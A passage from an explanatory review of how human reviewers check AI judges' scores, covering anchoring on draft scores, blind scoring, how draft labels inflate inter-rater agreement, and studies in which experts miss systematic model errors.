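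The model's matching still needs checking, but this is easier than blind scoring on a five-point scale. A physician can quickly say whether an answer warns about bleeding, and the hospital can use a random sample of the physician's decisions to correct the model's counts as before.

Experts stay independent only if they write the criteria themselves. In Szymanski and colleagues' workshops, the teaching experts could see the judge's ratings while they edited criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test of how well models solve business-school cases, used a stricter procedure. Annotators read the case and an expert solution, then wrote at least three criteria before seeing the model's answer. They graded the answer against their own criteria, and only then saw the automatic score, the reasoning behind it and the automatic rubric. Finally, they said whether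 they preferred the human or the automatic grading. Because each annotator knew by then which grading was their own, this preference is weaker evidence than the grades they gave before seeing the automatic score.

### Scoring first and seeing the model's score afterwards

That order gives an evaluator a blind score and a second opinion on the same item. Several experiments have tested how this order affects people's judgment, though mostly on decisions other than scoring AI outputs.

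Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and its third rating contradicted the evidence. For that defendant, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

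The people who had judged first then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% of their final verdicts were right, not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the rating at the start. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, repeated both results. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who had not yet seen a wrong rating rated innocent-looking defendants at 18 on average, compared with 28 among those who had seen one. But judging first made no difference to the verdicts people gave after seeing the AI's rating.

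An evaluator who uses this order must therefore save the first score. If the hospital lets physicians overwrite it, the benefit may disappear.

Dietz cites this study as evidence that people who see a system's assessment first usually agree with it blindly, but only 25 of the 150 people in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment accepted the wrong rating. About 45% noticed the conflict and compromised by choosing "medium", which was neither the system's rating nor the right verdict. A hospital that checked only for unchanged drafts would count people like them as careful reviewers.

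*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a benefit that did last into the final answers. Student teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. Half the AI recommendations were sound, and half contained a plausible mistake. The table shows how often the final plan and reason both matched an expert panel's choice.

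| AI recommendation | Students judged first | Students saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The students who saw misleading advice first did worse than a third group who had no AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. Yan's results may differ from Agudo's because Yan's students gave their own answer again after seeing the advice, while Agudo's participants had to confirm or modify the AI's answer. A designer can easily choose how to word that last step.

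Judging first would help less with a good model judge. If 80% of the recommendations had been sound, and students had responded to sound and unsound ones as they did here, judging first would have raised overall accuracy only from about 60% to 63%. People might also trust advice more when it is usually right, and so be more likely to accept its rare mistakes. Yan's sample was too small to rule out that judging first moderately reduces accuracy when the advice is sound.

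According to a review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who decide first rely less on wrong recommendations, but experts who do so also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgment. A physician who has committed to a score may be reluctant to admit having missed something. Deciding first is also less popular with users. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of diagnosis from medical images, people who saw the AI's findings immediately were at higher risk of anchoring on them, but they found the AI more useful than people who had to commit first did, and felt that it made them faster and more confident.

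### Where separate scoring falls short

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but doesn't change individual scores. A hospital can learn that its judge passes six answers too many in every hundred, but not which six. That is enough to choose a chatbot or report a pass rate, but it doesn't help the patient who received the ibuprofen answer or a student whose essay the model marked two grades too low. Subtracting the average error from every score would also penalise students whom the model had marked correctly. When each score affects someone, a person has to review the individual case.

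A small random sample is also poor at detecting rare problems. If 2% of questions involve drug interactions, a sample of 400 will contain about eight, too few to show whether the judge regularly gets them wrong. The hospital can sample such questions more heavily and adjust the weights, but only if it already suspects the judge has trouble with them.

Blind scoring takes as long as scoring from scratch, because the person doesn't see the model's score. The hospital's 400 scores give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,460 scores. Scoring first and then looking at the model's score takes even longer, because the person has to consider a second opinion after doing the whole task.

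The method also treats the human score as the truth. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, warn against this in education, where raters can agree closely and still share a bias. If all the raters judge engagement by raised hands, they will all overlook the quiet student who is paying attention. Random human errors only widen the margin of error around the corrected average, but a shared bias shifts the average by the full amount of the bias.

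People who score from scratch can also miss a great deal, as Riley and colleagues' translators did on their first pass. The hospital's physicians passed 13 answers that the judge had failed. If all 13 deserved to fail, the true pass rate would be about 63%, and the correction would have raised the estimate when it should have lowered it. Blind scores can't settle whether they deserved to fail, because they show only that the physicians and the judge disagree.

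To keep the first judgment independent, Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI then give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. In the hospital's sample, a second physician would review 50 of the 400 answers. If that physician doesn't know which verdict came from the judge, the hospital can also find out how often the judge was right and the first physician wrong.

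## Does higher agreement mean better scores?

If two physicians score a chatbot's answer separately and both call it unsafe, it probably is unsafe. Either could make a mistake, but they are unlikely to make the same one. That is why researchers accept agreement as evidence that scores are good when they have no answer key.

This reasoning assumes that scorers err independently, so one physician's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under that assumption, agreement even reveals accuracy. Suppose the hospital's physicians simply label answers "safe" or "unsafe", half the answers are safe, and each physician is right with probability p on both kinds. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

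agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each rater is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of answers. Both use each label half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. In this setup kappa equals (2p − 1)², where p is each rater's accuracy, so a researcher who knows only the kappa can calculate the accuracy as (1 + √0.36) / 2 = 0.8.

Real errors are never completely independent, because a vague rubric or a difficult answer can mislead everyone. A shared draft makes them even less independent, because every reviewer sees any mistake in it. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, say that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure good labels. Yet studies that report good results from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement, as Beck and colleagues point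 out.

### How a draft can raise agreement and lower accuracy

Suppose the physicians now see a draft label from a judge that is right on 75% of safe answers and 75% of unsafe ones. Each physician accepts the draft unchecked with probability 0.6, and otherwise judges the answer as well as before. A physician's accuracy falls from 80% to

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.77

Finding the agreement is easier if we separate the right drafts from the wrong ones. When the draft is right, a physician is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. When the draft is wrong, only a physician who checks it can be right, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

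- Agreement when the draft is right: 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853
- Agreement when the draft is wrong: 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.565
- Overall agreement: 0.75 × 0.853 + 0.25 × 0.565 = 0.781

Agreement has risen from 68% to 78%, and kappa from 0.36 to 0.56, mostly because the two physicians now share more mistakes. Both are wrong on 12% of answers, up from 4%, while both are right on 66%, up from only 64%. A researcher who still assumed that their errors were independent would infer from the new kappa that each physician was right 87% of the time, when the true figure is 77%.

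The next table varies only the judge's accuracy. Its last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three physicians.

| Accuracy of the draft | One physician right | Two physicians agree | Kappa | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 89.6% |
| 50% | 62% | 71% | 0.42 | 61.2% |
| 75% | 77% | 78% | 0.56 | 79.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.59 | 83.4% |
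| 85% | 83% | 81% | 0.62 | 87.1% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 0.65 | 90.8% |

With these numbers, drafts that are right more than 40% of the time raise agreement. Even drafts chosen by coin toss would raise it, while cutting accuracy to 62%. A physician working alone is right 80% of the time, so drafts improve the physician's accuracy only if they are right more often than that.

### Majority votes

A draft must be even more accurate to improve a majority vote. If each of three physicians is right with probability r, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r). Without a draft, r is 0.8 and the majority is right 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6% of the time. With the 75% draft, the formula gives 0.982 when the draft is right (r = 0.92) and 0.242 when it is wrong (r = 0.32), so the majority is right 0.75 × 0.982 + 0.25 × 0.242 = 79.7% of the time. The draft must be about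 88% accurate before the majority does better with it than without it. Between 80% and 88%, the draft makes each physician more accurate but the majority less accurate, because the physicians correct one another's mistakes less often.

Adding physicians doesn't solve this. A majority vote of five working from scratch would be 94.2% accurate, but five who had seen the 75% accurate draft would reach only 79.4%, slightly less than three who had seen it. As the panel grows, accuracy falls towards the draft's own 75%, because most physicians are wrong when the draft is wrong, and adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

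Theorists of voting know this as the problem of the opinion leader, someone whose view each voter adopts with a fixed probability. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, developed the model, and Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extended it to voters of differing ability and more than two options. They proved that a large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly, however bad the leader, if the probability of following the leader is below

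Δ / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the gap between the voters' average chance of picking the right option unaided and their chance of picking any wrong one. For the physicians, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the limit is 0.375, so accepting 60% of drafts unchecked is far too many.

More accurate drafts can also lower the accuracy of the final scores if experts trust them more. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good*, compared a leader who is right 80% of the time and followed by voters 20% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time and followed 5% of the time. Large groups did better with the less accurate leader. The voters were right only 55% of the time by themselves, so even a little deference did damage. The same can happen with three competent physicians. If they accept 20% of the drafts from a judge that is right 75% of the time, their majority is right 87.5% of the time. If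 they accept 60% of the drafts from a judge that is right 85% of the time, their majority is right 87.1% of the time.

Independent scorers are less likely to agree on a wrong score with a five-point scale than in the two-label example. Physicians who misjudge an answer that deserves a 2 may give it a 1, a 3 or a 4, so a majority rarely settles on the same wrong score. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness* (2026) proves a similar result for the answers a model gives to equivalent versions of one problem. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the errors, any answer given more than half the time must be right. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, even near-unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. When the model drafts a 4 for the answer that deserves a 2, the physicians' errors concentrate on 4 in the same way.

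### Other reasons agreement might rise

The example assumes that physicians accept wrong drafts as readily as right ones, which is unfair to careful reviewers. Suppose wrong drafts often look odd, so the physicians accept 70% of the right drafts unchecked but only 30% of the wrong ones. With the same 75% judge, their agreement would be 79%, almost the same as before, but their accuracy would rise to 84.5%. The agreement figure can't tell a hospital which kind of physician it has. The same goes for the rise from 56% to 72% in exact agreement with GPT-4o in the TREC citation study, and for the greater consensus in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*

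A draft can raise agreement by reducing carelessness. If an answer leaves out a dose and only one of two physicians notices, their scores will differ, but a draft that mentions the omission makes both more likely to catch it. Drafts can also teach reviewers how to apply the rubric. After fifty drafts, physicians may have learned that an answer with a missing warning loses two points, and they will then agree more even on answers that have no draft. A hospital could test for this by removing the drafts partway through. If agreement stayed high, that would suggest the physicians had learned a shared standard, but it might be the judge's standard rather than the one the hospital intended.

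Berzak and colleagues measured how much agreement rises when reviewers correct mistakes without a common draft. For each of 300 newspaper sentences, two students marked the grammar from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of those versions. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, and agreement on sentence structure from 88.3% to 90.3%. Because the reviewers started from different versions, they were probably fixing slips. In the Penn Treebank's experiment, agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% from scratch and 96.5% when people corrected a program's labels. Anchoring may explain some of this larger rise, but the Treebank's annotators were less experienced and probably had more slips to fix.

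### Telling anchoring from improvement

The hospital can use three comparisons to tell the undiscriminating physicians in the first example from the careful ones in the second. The table shows what it would find in each case.

| | No draft | Accept 60% of all drafts | Accept 70% of right drafts, 30% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician right | 80% | 77% | 84.5% |
| Agreement, both saw the same draft | – | 78% | 79% |
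| Agreement, each saw a different judge's draft | – | 65% | 74% |
| Agreement with a physician who saw no draft | 68% | 66% | 71% |
| Final label wrong where the draft is wrong | 20% | 68% | 44% |

Careful and undiscriminating physicians differ most clearly when reviewers get different drafts. If the two judges err independently, the undiscriminating physicians' agreement falls to 65%, below the 68% agreement among people working from scratch, while the careful physicians' agreement stays above 68%. In practice, two language models share some of their errors, as Berzak's two parsers did, and these shared errors will keep agreement artificially high.

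The hospital could also show half its physicians the label "safe" and the other half "unsafe" for the same answers. Among the undiscriminating physicians, the two groups' rates of answering "safe" would differ by 60 percentage points, which is the rate at which they accept drafts unchecked. This test requires no answer key, but it measures the draft's influence without showing whether that influence is harmful. The careful physicians' rates would differ by 38 points even though the draft makes them more accurate.

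A comparison with other people's blind scores, which Riley and colleagues used for translations, does show the direction of the change. Agreement with the blind scorers falls from 68% to 66% if the draft misleads reviewers and rises to 71% if it helps them. The differences are small because the blind scorers also make mistakes, and a hospital would need several thousand answers to detect a two-point drop reliably.

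Planting errors in drafts shows how reviewers respond to a wrong draft, but the test needs a control group of reviewers who see no draft. The undiscriminating physicians leave 68% of planted errors in place, but physicians who had seen no draft would have given the same wrong label to 20% of those answers. Without the control group, a hospital would attribute to the draft some mistakes that its physicians would have made anyway.

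The choice of comparison group matters a lot. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and label each one normal or abnormal. Three people worked on each video with a program's draft and three without. Agreement was 0.67 with the draft and 0.62 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then compared each person's work with the consensus of all six. Both groups matched it about equally well (0.64 and 0.63), and the researchers concluded that the drafts had reduced noise without distorting anyone's judgement.

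But half of the physicians behind that consensus had seen the draft. If the draft influenced their labels, it also influenced the consensus used to score them. For example, if three physicians accepted the draft uncritically and three worked from scratch, those who saw the draft would match the six-person majority on 83% of answers and the others on only 78% (counting a tie as half a match), even though the others are more accurate. So equal scores are not evidence against anchoring. A fairer test would have compared each physician with only the unassisted physicians, excluding that physician's own labels.

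### When several scores are reasonable

So far each answer has had one right label, but many scoring tasks allow more than one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher would call effective support and another would call giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible, and researchers can learn from the disagreement that their categories don't determine which label to use.

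A draft score can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose half the hospital's physicians would give a cautious but vague answer a 3, and half would give it a 4. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 50% of the time. If each physician sees a draft score of 4 and has a 60% chance of accepting it unchecked, 80% of them will give a 4 and agreement will rise to 68%. The scores are no more accurate, because neither 3 nor 4 was wrong. The higher agreement hides the fact that the hospital's rubric doesn't say how much vagueness matters. The hospital will also treat 4 as the right score from then on and mark down any other judge that gives a 3.

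Not all disagreement is this valuable. Berzak and colleagues cite a study by Sampson and Babarczy in which most disagreements between expert grammarians, who had a detailed rulebook, were simply mistakes. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the disagreements are valuable or just mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert examined the disputed items and used them to look for recurring errors by the model.

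Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task being ambiguous. They give the model's instructions to two new people who had no part in making the answer key, and count how often the people and the model each miss the key by one point, or by two or more. If the people miss by one point at rate h and the model at rate m, the share of all items they attribute to ambiguity is

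m × h / (h + m)

If the judge is one point off on 30% of answers and the new physicians on 20%, the formula attributes the judge's errors on 12% of answers to ambiguity and those on the other 18% to the judge itself. This split is somewhat arbitrary, because whenever the judge and the physicians miss equally often, the formula attributes exactly half of the judge's errors to ambiguity, whether or not both missed on the same items. Treating small and large errors separately is more useful, because giving a 3 instead of a 4 often reflects a reasonable difference in judgment, while giving a 1 rarely does. The new physicians must also work without drafts, or they will copy some of the judge's errors and make the task look more ambiguous than it is.

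When an item has several reasonable answers, Thomas and colleagues suggest letting annotators give it more than one label and record how confident they are. A reviewer could similarly mark a drafted score as acceptable but not the only acceptable one.

### What to report

In recent guidance, Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to stop treating agreement as a pass mark. They criticise papers that report only that the raters discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80, since this can force a consensus on questions that have no single answer. They want researchers to describe the raters' expertise, how the rubric developed, and how the raters settled disagreements. One review they cite found that 51.5% of articles on AI in higher education gave no reliability measure or coding protocol.

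A single measure of agreement can also mislead. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a survey of how researchers in language technology report human annotation, used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of scorers. Two people gave identical labels 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. A model matched human labels less often, 74.8% of the time, but had a higher alpha, 0.602. Either the people or the model could look more consistent if a paper gave only one of these measures, depending on which it gave.

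*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds that a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study if its errors are related to what the study measures. If the hospital's judge is wrong on 5% of answers, and most of those concern drug interactions, a comparison of two chatbots on that topic could be worthless.

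Readers of a draft-and-revise study also need to know whether the reviewers saw the same draft, and how often they agree on a sample scored from scratch. This matters most when researchers use agreement to justify replacing people with a model. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2025 procedure, the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items to see whether it matches the group as well as an individual person does. In the hospital example, the 75% judge matches a physician working from scratch 65% of the time, slightly less often than two such physicians match each other (68%). Once the undiscriminating physicians have seen its drafts, it matches them 86% of the time, while they match each other 78%. The judge would then appear to score better than any of the physicians, although it is still the least accurate.

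## Do reviewers correct a model's systematic errors?

Suppose the hospital's rubric gives a 4 to an answer with "at most a minor omission", and the judge treats every missing warning as minor. If a chatbot leaves out that an allergy tablet may cause drowsiness, 4 is a fair score. If it leaves out the warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, 4 is far too high. But a physician checking the draft score for the second answer sees one omission and a score that seems to fit the rubric. Nothing on the screen prompts the physician to question how the judge interpreted "minor", which they would have to do to catch the mistake.

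Slips are easier to catch than systematic errors. If the model confuses grams with milligrams and gives a correct answer a 1, the score plainly doesn't fit the answer.

A systematic error repeats, so a physician who saw twenty answers with missing warnings side by side might notice that the model had given them all a 4. But reviewers usually see items one at a time, mixed in with others, and may come to see 4 as the normal score for a missing warning. The error may also affect the items that people find hardest. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 labelled tutors' actions in lessons. The models agreed modestly with experts (kappa 0.38 to 0.58) and struggled with actions whose meaning depended on the social situation.

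### Slips and rule errors in emissions figures

Beck and colleagues planted both kinds of error in their experiment on greenhouse gas emissions. Each of the 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a draft figure for one year and one "scope", such as direct emissions or emissions from purchased electricity. The researchers wrote the drafts themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made in an earlier project. They measured performance on seven of the tables, four with wrong drafts and three with correct ones.

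| Draft | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: digits confused or invented | 82% |
| Wrong: real figure, but from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: real figure, but the rules exclude it | 31% |
| Right, but only a specialist would know why | 21% |

The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Most people therefore accepted the rule error while the rule was on their screen. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong drafts and 55 on tables with right ones, and the average was the same whether or not they judged the draft correctly. Looking for unusually quick approvals therefore wouldn't have found the missed errors.

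The 31% is less reliable than the sample size suggests. There were four wrong drafts and four types of error, so each type seems to have appeared in only one of the scored tables, and that table may have been hard for other reasons. Everyone saw a draft, so the experiment can't show how many people would have broken the same rule without one. Crowdworkers also lack the training of an accountant or a physician. The clearest example is in the last row of the table, where 79% of people rejected a correct figure because they didn't know the difference between the two methods BlackBerry's report used to account for emissions from electricity.

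If reviewers do catch slips much more often than rule errors, revision raises the share of rule errors among the errors that remain. Suppose the draft scores contain 50 slips and 50 rule errors, and reviewers catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the rule errors. About 9 slips and 34 rule errors remain. Revision has removed more than half of the errors, but rule errors now make up almost four-fifths of the total, up from half. A hospital that wants its chatbot's average score would have paid its physicians largely to fix slips, which mostly cancel out in an average.

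### Effort, early impressions, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task to see what makes people check more carefully. One was how much work a correction took. Half the participants only had to mark a drafted figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one. The extra work led people to reject fewer drafts, whether the drafts were right or wrong.

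The abstract stresses the first effect and presents the extra step as a cause of error. But overall accuracy was slightly higher when people had to type a correction (68% against 66%), and a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics found no difference. The requirement may have prevented some unfounded rejections, because people who can't find a better number may go back to the draft. But much of this could come from one table. The published rates imply that people rejected about a third of the correct drafts, and that the BlackBerry table accounted for around four-fifths of those rejections.

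The effect on accuracy also depends on how good the drafts are. More than half of the scored drafts in this experiment were wrong. In a project where only one draft in five is wrong, accuracy would depend more on leaving correct drafts alone, so requiring a correction might raise it further. Reviewers would still accept more of the model's errors, which are more likely to be systematic than the mistakes people make when they reject a good draft. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which drafts are wrong and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a draft takes no more effort than accepting it.

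They also tested whether first impressions affected later judgments. The drafts for the first three tables were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. This doesn't fit earlier research on automation bias, but ten tables may be too few for trust to build up, or people may have assessed each table independently.

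A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. It may have been too small (£0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee) or seemed out of reach. Participants may also have been trying hard already but been unable to apply the rules.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong drafts and were less accurate. Sceptics changed more correct drafts, but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may undercorrect when they check their own systems.

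Participants were not randomly assigned their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Scepticism was also unusually useful here because so many of the drafts were wrong. Someone who rejected every draft would have scored 57%, not far below the average participant. If 90% of the drafts were right, a sceptical reviewer could easily introduce more errors than they corrected.

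### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers across Greece, who, unlike crowdworkers, grade for a living. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own subject, with five answers, a list stating which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Either four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, or only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

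The main measure was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 (the 5 is lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The headline result is that the gap was 22% larger when a harsh mark was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. This percentage is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap for marks labelled as a colleague's. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both cases together did find that the label's effect differed between them.

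All the teachers saw a proposed mark, so the experiment tests the effect of the label but can't show what teachers would have done without a draft. The label also mattered less than the error itself. Teachers who thought that a colleague had marked too harshly still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the original error. They did so even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out, and reviewers have no such list for a judge model's systematic errors.

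The lenient case may be more worrying for people who evaluate chatbots. Model judges are often too generous, as GPT-4o was in the TREC citation study, and the teachers left more than 60% of the lenient error in place regardless of who had supposedly made it. Some teachers may dislike giving a student 2 out of 10. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade, so a mark above 2 wasn't always an oversight.

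The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero in the other groups, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that the groups differ. This pattern fits the finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors. Goulas and colleagues explain the effect mainly by how competent teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh case. Each teacher also graded only one exercise. A teacher who saw forty scripts all marked three points too low might have realised that the AI was too strict.

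### Wrong drafts compared with no draft

Megagon Labs, a research laboratory, describes an experiment from a 2024 paper. A language model labelled short texts and explained each label, and a second program picked out the labels most likely to be wrong. People then relabelled those texts. One group saw nothing from the model, another saw its label, and a third saw the label and the explanation.

When the model was wrong, people who saw its label were less accurate than people who didn't, and adding its explanation made no difference. When the model was right, people were more accurate with the label, and more accurate still with the explanation as well. The overall effect therefore depended on the task. People were most accurate with both the label and the explanation when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the three groups didn't differ significantly when identifying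 a writer's stance.

The model's errors in that experiment were a mixture, but the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a test of errors that all ran in the same direction. Participants chose between job applicants, and some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was biased to varying degrees. Those who saw no recommendations showed little bias, while those who saw them mirrored the AI, following its choices around 90% of the time when the bias was severe. Someone comparing a few applicants can usually find a reason to prefer any of them, so a biased recommendation rarely looks absurd, and the bias shows up only across many choices.

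### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

Reviewers coped much better in one well-documented case. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The program summarised hundreds of items of government data about a family in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the program flagged the call for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

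The county later discovered that some of the database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had been seeing incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

The workers did take the program into account. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards 71%. But they were less likely to investigate calls flagged by mistake (57%) than flagged calls overall (66%). They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. The home visits suggest that they were right. More than half of the investigated families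 with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They still investigated 57% of wrongly flagged calls, compared with 45% of calls overall. Most of the errors were small, though, so many of the wrongly flagged families may have been at fairly high risk anyway.

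The workers may not have spotted the fault. They had the phone call, and they could open the family's records, which still held the correct information. Someone who relied on those sources would reach a sensible decision without asking why the score was low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reasons for the good results were this access and the fact that the workers had learned the job before the program existed. They wonder whether people hired later would do as well. They also note that the program displayed only a score. A summary of the data behind it might have revealed the zeros, or might have discouraged workers from opening the records.

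The hospital's physicians are in a similar position when the judge misses a warfarin interaction, because they know about drug interactions from their own training. They are less able to catch the error when the judge misreads the rubric, because they have the same text as the judge and no separate record to check it against, much like the crowdworkers with their emissions rules. Whether reviewers correct a systematic error probably depends as much on the kind of error as on their skill.

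### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If independent information protects reviewers from the model's errors, an evaluator could have the model collect information but hide its score from them. Google DeepMind, which relies on human raters to judge its models, warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

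*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of showing people an AI assistant's work. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant had already searched the web for each claim, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and reached a verdict with a level of confidence. Ten separate groups saw different parts of this material, or none. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts were right on 60.5% of these, while people without help averaged 69.3%.

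The search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations did not lower accuracy. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right about 85% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

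Another group saw arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", which neither helped nor misled them. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at the task. Showing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence now made people less accurate overall. The hospital's physicians may be more like these practised raters than like the beginners.

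These results favour a different design from draft-and-revise, one in which reviewers see only the evidence and no draft score. The evidence can also omit whatever the judge missed. If the judge overlooks warfarin, it won't look up the drug's interactions, and the physician will get three reliable quotations about the correct dose of ibuprofen but none about the interaction.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

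The 280 sentences were unusual, because the assistant was more accurate than the people on most of the others. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote. Even with help, people who rated every sentence were less accurate than the assistant, so accepting all of its labels would have produced better results.

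A reviewer improves a set of drafts only by fixing more wrong ones than the number of right ones they spoil. If a share p of the drafts is right, the reviewer must satisfy

(share of wrong drafts fixed) × (1 − p) > (share of right drafts spoiled) × p

The better the drafts, the less room the reviewer has for mistakes. The table shows the limit on mistakes for a reviewer who fixes half of the wrong drafts.

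| Drafts that are right | Right drafts the reviewer can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

Beck's participants corrected about two-thirds of the wrong drafts and, excluding the BlackBerry table, made about a tenth of the correct ones wrong. At those rates, they would lower the accuracy of any set of drafts that was more than about 87% correct. The two clinicians who rated bias in medical trials made none of the correct drafts wrong, so careful experts can revise drafts without lowering their accuracy, at least with weaker drafts.

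Jain and colleagues dealt with the problem by sending people only the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was low. Unaided people, by majority vote, were right on 71.3% of these, which raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw the quotations, accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%, though some of those raters had taken part before and practice may have helped them. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

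Routing by confidence does little about systematic errors, because a model that has misunderstood a rule can give wrong answers with high confidence. The published figures imply that the assistant was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. Reviewers never saw the other 125 or so, more than half of the errors, just as TREC's assessors never saw the relevant passages that Umbrela had filtered out.

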